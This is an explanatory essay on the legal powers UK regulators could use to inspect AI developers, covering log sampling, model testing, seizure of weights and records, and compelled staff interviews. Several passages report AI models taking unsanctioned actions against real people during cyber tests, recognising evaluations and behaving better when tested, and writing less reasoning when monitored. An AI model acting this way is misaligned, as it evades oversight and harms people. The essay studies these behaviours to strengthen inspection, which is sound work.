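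Logs record what staff and models did before anyone knew that an inspector would look, but searches of them can miss rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

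An inspector drawing at random from the first 141,000 could not have found the fourth incident, because the company's own list left it out. Drawing from all 481 million would hardly have helped. If each incident had left one transcript, a million random transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. An inspector has to search for rare events instead of sampling at random. Random samples are better for checking claims about what usually happens, for example that a monitoring program covers every internal use of a model.

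A log also contains only what the model wrote down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

A random sample of training data would show roughly what mix of material a company holds, but it too would almost certainly miss rare items, such as a few hundred dangerous documents among billions. It also would not show which data the company used in a particular training run.

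A reading from a chip is like an air sample. It can record the chip's serial number, how much power it is drawing and how busy it is, but not what it was doing last year. A single reading may not be enough to tell whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions. Chip readings fit the existing law best of all these samples, because paragraph (f) lets inspectors take measurements even when there is no sign of danger.

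To test a model on the developer's own system, the inspector would set the tasks and the model would work with the tools, permissions and monitors that staff use every day. Independent evaluators have begun to do something similar by agreement. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outsiders work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and reports a first pilot with OpenAI. If a model completes a dangerous task, the inspector knows that it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because she may have set the task badly or the model may have held back.

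Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. In a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. The 1974 Act's duty to consult about the dangers of a test would be at least as useful for tests of AI models as for tests in a workshop.

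### Whether weights and logs are "articles"

The powers to sample, test and take away apply to an "article or substance". Schedule 8 defines a substance as something solid, liquid or in the form of a gas or vapour. The 1974 Act's definition is much the same but also includes micro-organisms. Model weights are not a substance under either definition, so the powers cover them only if they are articles.

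Section 53 of the 1974 Act defines an "article for use at work" as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. But section 20 uses "article" on its own, without a definition. In ordinary English an article is a physical object.

English courts have mostly treated information as separate from the object that holds it. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal thought that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database withheld it until the publisher paid its fees. A garage may keep a car until the owner pays for repairs, but that right depends on possessing the car. The Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database in this sense, although they can possess the machine that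 stores it. In 2021, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that downloaded software could be "goods" under a directive protecting commercial agents.

The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in force since 2 December 2025, does not make digital things possessable or turn them into "articles" under other statutes. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things that a person can physically possess and rights that they can enforce only by legal action. Under the Act, a digital thing may be property even if it is neither, but the courts still have to decide which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, had in mind assets such as crypto-tokens, where one person's control excludes everyone else's. Weights differ, because anyone with access to a file of them can copy it and leave the owner's copy untouched.

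None of these cases interpreted section 20, and a court might read a safety statute more broadly than a contract for software. A server is plainly an article, and an inspector could also argue that the data on it is part of its physical state. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because altering data had changed the magnetic particles on the disks. If a factory robot injures someone, an inspector who tests the robot necessarily tests the software that moves it.

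That argument probably works for the robot. It is much weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin, because the danger comes from the information and the server is harmless. It is also of little use when a company spreads a model over many encrypted drives, since each drive would be unreadable on its own.

Schedule 8 suggests that logs, and probably weights, are better read as documents, because paragraph 16 defines a document as including "information recorded in any form". An inspector can demand and copy a document she needs even if there is no sign of danger, but she cannot dismantle or test it as she could an article. HSE's power to order things left undisturbed may reach further than its other powers, because "anything therein" is broader than "article", but it would not cover files the company stores elsewhere. A new Act could avoid these arguments by naming software, data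 and model weights.

### The CMA's power to order a test

Parliament has already written a power that does not depend on the word "article". Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA send an information notice to anyone who may have information relevant to its digital markets functions. The notice may require the recipient to generate information, keep information it would not otherwise have kept, change how it treats some or all of its users, or "perform a specified demonstration or test".

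The CMA could, for example, order a search company to run the same thousand queries through two versions of its ranking system and hand over the results. It does not have to suspect a breach to do this, as it does to enter the company's offices. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also contains a power of access (section 71) and a duty to preserve information (section 80).

The main limit on the section 69 power is that the CMA can use it only for its digital markets functions, which concern very large firms with "strategic market status". Under section 2 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a firm can have this status only if it has substantial and entrenched market power, has a position of strategic significance in a digital activity linked to the United Kingdom, and meets a turnover condition. The CMA must investigate a firm before designating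 it. It can also send notices to other firms, but only for information relevant to these functions. The CMA could not use section 69 to find out whether a model helps people make weapons or tries to escape human control. An AI law could copy the wording and attach it to a safety duty. The company would still run the test, so the regulator would want an inspector present.

### Models that recognise a test

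Sampling a solvent does not change its composition, but a machine can behave differently when it is tested. In 2015, car emissions regulators learned that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars polluted far more. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to do this, whereas an AI model may change its behaviour during a test without anyone at the company intending it.

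On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

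A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

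Two experiments from November give a partial answer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work for OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the instructions said the task was from a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Its predecessor took the shortcut in 57% and 53% of runs respectively. peralice calls the work very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, since the added line also hinted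 at what the test was for.

An inspector should therefore trust a bad result more than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to re-create the exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.

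Car regulators responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. The equivalent for AI is for the inspector to choose a sample of logs from ordinary work after the work is done. If a model behaves well in her test and badly in the logs, she knows not to rely on the test. Logs don't remove the problem entirely, because a model may suspect it is being tested during real work too, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

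Keeping the purpose of a test secret conflicts with the firm's right to have someone present. An engineer who knows the tasks in advance could adjust the model or its instructions to suit them. A statute could require the inspector to record a hash of the model's weights and copy its instructions on arrival, before revealing any tasks. The engineer could then watch the whole test and keep a copy of the results.

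## Copying records and seizing equipment

An officer can get hold of a company's file in four ways. She can require the company to produce it, so that staff find it and show it to her. She can copy it and leave the original. She can take the original, for example because she suspects that someone has altered a date in it. Or she can take the laptop or server that holds it, along with thousands of other files that she may have no right to read.

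HSE and ONR inspectors have broad powers to demand and copy documents, but very little power to remove them. CMA officers with a warrant can use all four methods.

| What the officer does | HSE | ONR | CMA with a section 28 warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a document | Yes, if the firm must keep it by law or the inspector needs to see it | The same | Yes |
| Copies it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the original | Briefly, to copy it | No express power | Yes, if it is at risk or too hard to copy on site |
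| Takes a device holding mixed material | Only if the device appears dangerous | The same, or if desirable for nuclear security | Yes, if officers cannot reasonably sort the material on site |

### Documents that HSE and ONR can demand

An HSE inspector may demand any record that health and safety law requires a firm to keep, such as the report of a crane's last examination. The inspector may also demand any other document they need to see for their investigation. HSE tells its inspectors that this covers anything that helps them decide whether to prosecute. Paragraph 16 of Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013* gives ONR inspectors the same powers.

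An inspector does not have to explain why she needs a record that the law requires a firm to keep. If a developer has no duty to log its training runs, it can truthfully tell an inspector that it has no log. A law to let inspectors check compute would therefore have to specify which records developers must keep, and for how long.

HSE inspectors have no right to seize original documents. If there is no copier on site, an inspector may take a document away to copy it, but must leave a notice identifying it, record why she took it, and return it once she has copied it.

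HSE advises inspectors who need computer records to start by asking the firm to print them and to say whether, as far as it knows, the computer is working properly. If the firm is uncooperative, or the inspector has to prove that someone falsely dated an entry, she can bring a computer expert to extract the information. In exceptional cases, where she knows that a computer holds a large amount of relevant material, the expert may copy the whole hard drive, which is called "imaging". HSE prefers imaging to removing the computer because the firm can soon use it again.

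An ONR inspector can require electronic information in a legible form, or in a form the inspector can readily make legible. This works for logs, but if a company printed out a trillion model weights, the inspector would learn almost nothing from them.

Both regulators' inspectors can also seize an article or substance to make it harmless, destroying it if necessary, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is causing imminent danger of serious personal injury. This would be a clumsy way to stop a dangerous AI model, since destroying one server would not affect copies of the model on others.

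### Legal professional privilege

HSE and ONR inspectors cannot compel a firm to produce privileged documents. Section 30 of the *Competition Act 1998* protects firms from the CMA in a similar way. The privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it.

English law recognises two forms of legal professional privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to give or get legal advice. Litigation privilege covers documents whose dominant purpose is to help with a lawsuit or prosecution that is under way or that the firm expects. Unlike legal advice privilege, it can cover an outside expert's report.

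HSE tells inspectors that they can demand a report that a firm wrote simply because there had been an incident, or to prevent another, but not an engineer's report that the firm obtained to decide whether to fight a case in court. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the developer's engineers would probably write an account of what went wrong so that they could fix it, and an inspector could require that account. If the company expected a lawsuit and its lawyers commissioned the account to prepare for it, the inspector probably could not.

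Privilege may protect a company's analysis of an incident but not the records that the analysis used, because sending an existing record to a lawyer does not make it privileged. An inspector could still demand the agent's logs.

### What a CMA warrant permits

Under section 28 of the *Competition Act 1998*, officers with a warrant may search the premises and copy any document that appears to be of the kind the warrant covers. They may take the document itself only if this seems necessary to preserve it or prevent interference with it, or if they cannot reasonably copy it there. They may keep a document they take for three months, but section 28 sets no such limit for copies. They may also protect documents in other ways, such as sealing a room overnight, and may require anyone to explain a document or say where it is.

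Officers may also require electronic information that is "accessible from the premises", even if the server is in another city. They had this power before 2024, but only for information that the officer in charge considered relevant to the investigation. The October 2024 text of the *Competition Act 1998* still had that wording in its section on homes. Under the current section 28, officers can require the information first and judge its relevance when deciding what to copy or take. The 2024 Act also lets them operate any equipment on the premises to get the information, and require people there to help.

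At a developer's London office, an officer could therefore have an engineer log in and open training records on a server that the company rents elsewhere. The outcome is less clear if a colleague outside the building cuts off the office's access as the officers enter. The CMA could argue that the records were accessible when the judge issued the warrant, and the company could reply that they no longer are.

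Intentionally obstructing officers acting under a warrant carries up to two years in prison, as does destroying or hiding a document after an officer has required it. The CMA can instead fine a business up to 1% of its turnover for obstruction or concealment, and up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a requirement. For these fines, concealing a document includes destroying the means of reproducing it, which ought to cover deleting an encryption key.

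The duty to keep evidence can begin before officers arrive. The law firm Ashurst's note *DMCC Act* explains that, under the 2024 Act, a business must preserve relevant documents once it knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating or is likely to do so.

### How a warrant defines its scope

The Ministry of Justice's *Competition Act Warrant* (2025) is the High Court's standard form, with blanks for the address, the legal ground for the warrant, and the subject matter and purpose of the investigation. Officers may copy documents "of the relevant kind", meaning the kind covered by the application the judge granted. The scope of the search therefore depends heavily on how the CMA describes the investigation's subject. If the CMA persuades the judge that someone would otherwise hide or destroy documents, the warrant may also cover other documents on the premises that relate to the investigation.

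The form names the officers and any experts who may go with them. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the officers must present the warrant on a weekday between 9.30am and 5.30pm. They give the occupier a copy and an explanatory note. If the building is empty, they must take reasonable steps to tell the occupier and, if they succeed, give the occupier or a lawyer a reasonable chance to attend.

If a judge could grant a similar warrant over the implausible compute figure described earlier, the blank for the subject in the CMA's warrant might be filled in as "suspected false reporting of the computation used to train Model A between January and March". Records of the relevant kind would include those showing which chips ran which jobs, electricity bills, and any messages about what figure to declare. The officers might need the size of the weights file to help estimate the compute, but they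 would have little reason to copy the weights.

A warrant for documents about "compliance with the duties of AI developers" would cover almost every document in a developer's building. The courts discourage warrants this broad. In *R (Energy Financing Team) v Bow Street Magistrates' Court* (2005), a case about fraud warrants, the High Court held that a warrant should be precise enough for both the officers and the people they search to know whether it covers a document.

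### Seize and sift

Officers often cannot tell during a search which files a warrant covers. A laptop may hold 50,000 emails, of which only 40 are relevant. Under the "seize and sift" powers in section 50 of the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001*, officers can take the laptop and sort its contents elsewhere if they cannot reasonably do so on the premises. They can also take material they would not otherwise be entitled to seize if they cannot reasonably separate it there from the material they are looking for and may seize.

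In deciding whether sorting on site is practicable, officers may consider only these factors:

- how long it would take
- how many people it would need
- whether it would damage property
- what equipment it would require
- whether separating the material would spoil it as evidence.

The list omits the risk of removing material from the premises, which would be the main concern with model weights. A firm could still argue that taking them was disproportionate under human-rights law, but it would be safer for an AI statute to address the risk directly.

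Under a special limit for the CMA, officers who may only copy a document can use seize and sift to copy the whole file that contains it, but not to take the original.

Seize and sift applies only to powers listed in the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001*. In June 2022 the list included the CMA's searches of business premises, searches under data protection law, and searches for evidence of offences involving chemical weapons or nuclear safeguards. It did not include the HSE and ONR powers described above. The 2024 Act added the CMA's searches of homes, where personal and business files may be on the same laptop.

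Because HSE is not on the list, its inspectors cannot take a mixed device to sort later. Firms also have less protection, because the 2001 Act's rules on sorting and returning material do not apply if HSE images a hard drive under its general power to do what is necessary.

On the day of the search, the officers must give the occupier a written notice of what they have taken and why, how to apply to a judge, and whom to ask about attending the first examination of the material. Section 53 of the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001* requires them to carry out this examination as soon as reasonably practicable, and only as far as needed to determine what they may keep. They must store the material apart from anything seized under other powers until they have finished the examination and returned the rest. They must also take into account that it is desirable to let the owner attend or send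 a representative.

Officers may end up with privileged documents that were stored on the same device as other material. The explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001* cover this situation and describe a duty to return the documents. Officers may keep a privileged item only if they cannot reasonably separate it from material they are entitled to keep without spoiling that material. Even then, they may use the privileged item only as far as necessary to use the rest.

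The Act does not require outsiders to do the sifting, but the High Court held in *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016) that an agency must have a system that keeps investigators from reading potentially privileged files until an independent lawyer has reviewed them. Technical staff from the agency who are not involved in the investigation may pick out those files. An AI regulator could similarly protect trade secrets by having engineers outside the investigation extract the relevant logs.

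The owner of seized material, or anyone else with an interest in it, can ask a judge to order its return. Under section 64 of the Act, the High Court hears applications about CMA seizures in England and Wales, while most others go to the Crown Court. If the applicant claims privilege over material taken by seize and sift, the officers must stop examining and copying it until the judge gives directions or the applicant agrees. If the officers could immediately get a new warrant for material they would otherwise have to return, the judge may let them keep it.

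Returning the originals may not settle a dispute if the authority keeps copies. *The Divisional Court and Part 2*, a note by the barristers' chambers St Philips, describes a case in which the tax authority, HMRC, seized records from Newcastle United football club. HMRC later closed its criminal investigation and agreed to return the paper documents, but it meant to keep digital copies that might help a civil investigation. The club applied to a judge to get the material back. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a regulator returned its hard drive but kept copies of the files.

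### How long copying takes

Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. The time to copy a file over a network link is

t = 8B ÷ R

where t is the time in seconds, B the number of bytes and R the speed of the link in bits per second. A byte contains eight bits. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, the weights take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A petabyte of logs, which is 1,000 terabytes, takes 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days.

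These are best-case figures, which assume that the link runs at full speed throughout and that the disks keep up. A checkpoint that also holds what the company needs to resume training may be several times larger than the weights alone. Even so, an officer could copy the weights, the most valuable thing in the building, in a morning and carry them out on a pocket-sized drive, while copying the records she needs would take over a week.

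The CMA's warrant lasts a month, so officers would have time for a copy that takes nine days. But they may take originals when they cannot reasonably copy them on the premises, and they could argue that nine days is unreasonable. Their case for removing the drives is stronger if the archive is larger, but the company may be using those drives to serve customers.

Selective copying avoids most of this. Suppose a company ran a million computing jobs last year and keeps a table with a 1,000-byte record of each. The whole table is one gigabyte and copies in under a second. The officer can use it to find the jobs that used the most chips, then copy the detailed logs for those jobs only. This relies on the table being complete, so she should compare it with something the same staff do not control, such as the electricity bill.

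The case for copying model weights is much weaker. A thief who took the regulator's copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the regulator would need security at least as good as the developer's, even though it may hardly ever open the file. Returning the copy would also achieve little, because the regulator could keep an identical one. The regulator would have to delete the copy and every backup, and satisfy the company that it had done so.

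A statute could require inspectors to examine weights on the developer's own machines unless a judge specifically allowed them to remove a copy. A judge might allow this if the company seemed about to destroy a model that was evidence of an offence. Officers who seized encrypted weights would need the key, which some authorities can get permission to demand under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

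### The search of Cambridge Analytica

The nearest British precedent for searching an AI developer is the Information Commissioner's search of Cambridge Analytica, a London political consultancy, in March 2018. The Commissioner, then Elizabeth Denham, headed the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforced data protection law. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz that collected data about the roughly 320,000 Facebook users who took it and about their friends. Facebook estimated that the quiz collected data about 87 million people in all. Cambridge Analytica used some of the data to target American voters.

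Denham demanded access to the company's records on 7 March. At the time, a judge could normally grant a warrant only after she had given seven days' notice and been refused access. On Monday 19 March she announced that she would apply for one. Auditors hired by Facebook were already in the company's office that evening, and left at the ICO's request. A High Court judge granted the warrant on Friday 23 March. ICO officers entered the office that night, 16 days after the demand, and the company had known throughout that they were likely to come.

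ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reports that officers carried out two warrants and seized 85 pieces of equipment, including servers, during the whole investigation. One of its graphics labels 700 terabytes of data as "seized", but the text explains that this total includes machines that people handed over voluntarily and information from cloud servers. Copying 700 terabytes over the link in the earlier example would take about six and a half days.

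Reading the seized material took far longer than the search. At the case's peak, more than 40 investigators worked on it full-time, and the ICO hired outside experts to recover data. The ICO was still going through the evidence in November 2018. Denham sent Parliament her final account, a letter with annexes, on 2 October 2020, just over two and a half years after the search. At a later parliamentary committee hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan asked why she had not produced the full report on the seized servers that her office had promised. Denham replied that the letter was extensive and that her office had already published three reports.

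By then Cambridge Analytica no longer existed, having gone into administration in 2018. The ICO said it would otherwise have imposed a substantial fine on the company. A regulator that took as long to investigate an AI developer would be reporting on models that the developer had replaced many times. Anthropic has used Claude to review millions of transcripts, which suggests that software could now do much of the reading, but a regulator would have to be careful about relying on a developer's own model to search that developer's files.

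The final letter, ICO (2020), describes a less remarkable company than its publicity suggested. Cambridge Analytica had bought large amounts of commercially available data, mostly about American voters, and combined it with the data it had obtained from Kogan. It built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff worried about their leaders' public claims about its influence. Denham found no evidence that it had worked on Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. She concluded that the vast volume of evidence had done little to change her initial understanding.

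The search was still worthwhile, because the ICO could check the company's account against what was on its machines. Investigators tried to work out how the company had processed personal data and whether someone else could repeat the method. An inspector would want to know similar things about a training run. They also found that the company had planned to move its data offshore to avoid the ICO's scrutiny, but had collapsed before it could. But some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior people refused to be interviewed, so the ICO had to rely partly on witnesses who were willing to talk.

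At the end of the investigation, the ICO began returning equipment to the company's administrators. It made sure that data and models were destroyed where necessary. Its forensic contractor was to destroy several items that nobody would admit to owning.

Parliament was already replacing the old data protection law when the search took place. According to the ICO, the investigation prompted Denham to ask for more powers, which she received in the Data Protection Act 2018. The Act, which took effect that May, lets the Commissioner send information notices to any person, not just organisations that control personal data, and demand an answer within 24 hours in urgent cases. It extended compulsory audits, previously confined almost entirely to public bodies, to private companies. It also made it an offence to destroy or falsify information to frustrate an information notice or a compulsory audit.

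Parliament kept the usual requirement for seven days' notice before a warrant. A judge can waive it if the case is urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search, as under the old law.

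## Questioning staff

In the Cambridge Analytica case, the ICO had the company's servers but could not summon the senior people who refused to be interviewed. It gained that power on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Information Commissioner can send an "interview notice" to anyone who works, or has worked, for an organisation that the Commissioner suspects of breaking data protection law.

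HSE, ONR and the CMA can already compel people to answer questions. Refusing to answer in a compelled interview is an offence or can lead to a fine. Each regulator's law limits how prosecutors may later use the answers.

### Who must answer, and who else may attend

Under section 20(2)(j) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an HSE inspector may question anyone she has reasonable cause to believe can give information relevant to her examination or investigation. This includes people who don't work for the firm, and the inspector doesn't need to suspect a breach. The witness may nominate one person to be present, and the inspector decides whether anyone else may attend. The inspector can also require the witness to sign a declaration that the answers are true.

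Paragraph 15 of Schedule 8 to the Energy Act 2013 gives authorised ONR inspectors almost the same power. But a witness who has nominated someone to attend need not answer unless that person is present, so a nominee who fails to turn up could delay the interview. It is an offence to refuse to answer or to prevent someone else from answering.

The CMA can question people only once it has opened an investigation. Parliament created this power, now section 26A of the *Competition Act 1998*, in the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. In August 2024 the section still covered only people connected to a business under investigation. The 2024 Act removed that limit, so the CMA can now question any individual, such as an engineer at a supplier. The interview may take place by video, and it can start as soon as the person receives the written notice.

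Section 26A has no rule on who may attend the interview. Under the CMA's December 2024 guidance, the person being questioned may ask to have a lawyer present. Officers already on the premises may wait a reasonable time for the lawyer to arrive, and meanwhile they may ask the person to stop using their phone and to stay with an officer. The CMA asks the person to confirm in writing that the transcript is accurate, but not to declare that their answers are true.

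| | HSE, section 20(2)(j) | ONR, Schedule 8 | CMA, section 26A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Anyone likely to have relevant information | The same | Any individual, on any relevant matter |
| Suspicion of a breach | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to open the investigation |
| Who may attend | The witness's nominee and anyone the inspector allows | The same, but the nominee must be there | Not in the section; guidance allows a lawyer |
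| Signed declaration of truth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use against the witness | None | None | Only for lying, or if the witness contradicts the answers in court and their own side raises them |
| Use against the company | Not barred | Not barred | Barred in prosecutions, except for false information |

Slides by Compass Chambers, a group of advocates, list untruthful answers to an HSE inspector as an offence. But section 20(7) makes a witness's answers inadmissible against them "in any proceedings", with no exception for a trial about the lie itself. Section 30A of the *Competition Act 1998* has such an exception, and so do the Information Commissioner's new powers. A law on AI should include one too, to deter witnesses from repeating a company's false statements to an inspector who is checking them.

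### Compelled, voluntary or under caution

HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Witness statements*, tells them to ask first for a voluntary statement under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, and to compel answers only as a second choice. By signing the statement, the witness accepts that they can be prosecuted for a wilful falsehood. The court can then accept the written statement without the witness attending, if no other party objects.

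A compelled statement lacks that acknowledgement, so the witness has to give the evidence in person in court, unless both sides formally agree its content or another limited exception applies. HSE can still use the statement to decide whether to prosecute, or to challenge the witness if they later give a different account for the defence.

An inspector who has grounds to suspect someone of an offence must caution them before asking about it. The grounds can fall short of proof, but HSE's *Interviewing suspects* requires more than a hunch. The caution begins "You do not have to say anything" and warns that leaving out something the person later relies on may harm their defence. The suspect can decline to attend an interview under caution, or can consult a solicitor in private and have the solicitor present. A prosecutor can use the suspect's answers against them, but not against anyone else.

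Suppose an engineer explaining how a monitoring system works tells an HSE inspector that he switched it off. If switching it off might be an offence, the inspector would have to stop taking the statement and offer him an interview under caution, and could no longer make him continue.

HSE's preference for voluntary statements makes sense because it often prosecutes, and such statements can be used at trial in place of the witness. An AI inspector who mainly wanted to check whether a declared figure was true would find a compelled answer more useful.

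### Self-incrimination and the Guinness case

The privilege against self-incrimination lets a person refuse to answer a question if the answer could expose them to prosecution. A compelled interview overrides it, so these laws restrict the later use of answers. The leading case concerns Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness.

In 1986 Guinness won a takeover battle, helped by an unlawful scheme to support its share price. Government inspectors interviewed Saunders nine times in 1987. The law required him to answer, and he could have gone to prison for refusing. At his trial, the prosecution read transcripts of the interviews to the jury over three days. Saunders testified that he had not known about a £5 million payment until the inspectors showed him the invoice, and the prosecution used the transcripts to contradict him. The jury convicted him on 12 counts, and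 the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

In *Case of Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to four that this use of his answers had made the trial unfair. The full text is on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The argument has four premises:

1. In a fair trial, the prosecution proves its case without evidence obtained by coercion against the will of the accused.
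2. A duty to answer, backed by a threat of prison, is coercion.
3. Compelled answers can incriminate people who admit nothing, because a prosecutor can use the answers to make them look dishonest.
4. The public interest in punishing complicated frauds does not justify an exception.

The British government argued that Saunders had admitted nothing to the inspectors, that documents about corporate fraud are often incomprehensible until somebody explains them, and that company directors are sophisticated people with good lawyers. The court accepted none of these arguments as a reason to use compelled answers at trial, though it left open whether the right against self-incrimination is absolute. The last two arguments could also be made about AI developers, whose logs may mean little to an outsider.

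Saunders had complained only about the use of his answers at trial, not about having to give them to the inspectors. The court thought that requiring the safeguards of a court hearing during an investigation would unduly hamper regulation. Letting inspectors compel answers but barring prosecutors from putting them to a jury therefore meets his objection. Under the CMA's rule, the prosecution could not have read out the transcripts to contradict Saunders unless his own side had first raised them.

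Under the new data protection law, witnesses may refuse to give answers that would reveal most kinds of offence. They cannot refuse on the ground that an answer would reveal an offence under data protection law, but a prosecutor for such an offence can use the answer only in circumstances like those in the CMA's rule.

These protections apply mainly to what people say, and much less to material they already have. The European Court of Human Rights excluded from protection material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples and documents seized under a warrant. English courts similarly distinguish between evidence that someone has to create and existing evidence they have to hand over. Section 20(7) does not expressly exclude a document that an inspector finds by following up an answer. An engineer who tells an inspector where the training logs are might therefore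 help to convict himself, even though his answer cannot be used in evidence against him.

### The employee's position and the company's

A company can claim the privilege against self-incrimination for itself, but its directors and staff cannot refuse to answer on its behalf. In *Tate Access Floors v Boswell* (1990), directors argued that the company was merely an extension of themselves, so its disclosures counted as theirs. The judge replied that people who benefit from a company's separate legal identity cannot disown it when it becomes inconvenient.

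Section 20(7) bars the use of compelled answers only against the person who gave them and that person's spouse or civil partner. HSE therefore considers that a director's compelled answers can be used against the company, citing a Court of Appeal decision on an environmental law with identical wording. The House of Lords later dismissed an appeal in that case without ruling on the point, so some doubt remains.

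The CMA's rule gives companies more protection. As of April 2024, section 30A stops a prosecutor from using a person's answers against a business they work for or used to work for, unless the charge is giving false information. But the CMA can still use an employee's answers when deciding whether to fine the employer over a cartel, because a fine of this kind is not a prosecution. An AI regulator with the power to fine developers could therefore work under the same rule with little loss of enforcement power.

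If an HSE inspector wants to question the company itself as a suspect, the inspector invites it to nominate a representative, who should bring written authority from the board. If the representative is also a suspect, HSE insists on two separate interviews, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an answer was evidence against the company or the representative.

### What an engineer could explain

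An inspector who demands every record about "Model A" may not receive the records of the most important run, even if the company answers honestly and in full, because staff called it something else. An engineer can tell her the name they used. He may also know about a run that nobody wrote up, a shared account that lets more people use a model than are on the access list, or a safeguard that a team disabled for a week to finish an experiment.

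What staff know is most useful to an inspector who cannot search, such as one from HSE. She can require an engineer to say where the records are, then require the company to produce them. She might also ask which sets of transcripts the company left out when it searched for incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four break-ins because of this kind of omission.

Interviews also have limits, because an engineer may know only his own part of the system and may misremember dates. If an AI agent started the run, perhaps no employee can say why. An inspector cannot compel the agent to answer, because it is not a "person", and questioning it would be a test of the model, subject to the doubts about tests described earlier.

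### Contracts, company lawyers and fear for one's job

Staff at AI developers commonly sign confidentiality agreements that cover what an inspector would ask about. Such an agreement cannot override a statutory duty to answer, so an engineer does not breach it by answering under compulsion, but might by volunteering the same facts. Some witnesses who are happy to talk may therefore prefer an inspector to compel them, so that they can tell their employer they had no choice.

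HSE's guide for Scotland, *Collecting witness evidence*, advises inspectors to consider using their power of compulsion where pressure from an employer may affect whether a witness tells the truth. It also tells them not to hint at compulsion while asking for a voluntary statement, because the hint could itself be undue pressure. The guidance for England and Wales lets inspectors explain that they have this power.

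Employees do not always know how far a contract binds them, and they can stand to lose a lot of money. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they would not promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms in 2024 after they became public.

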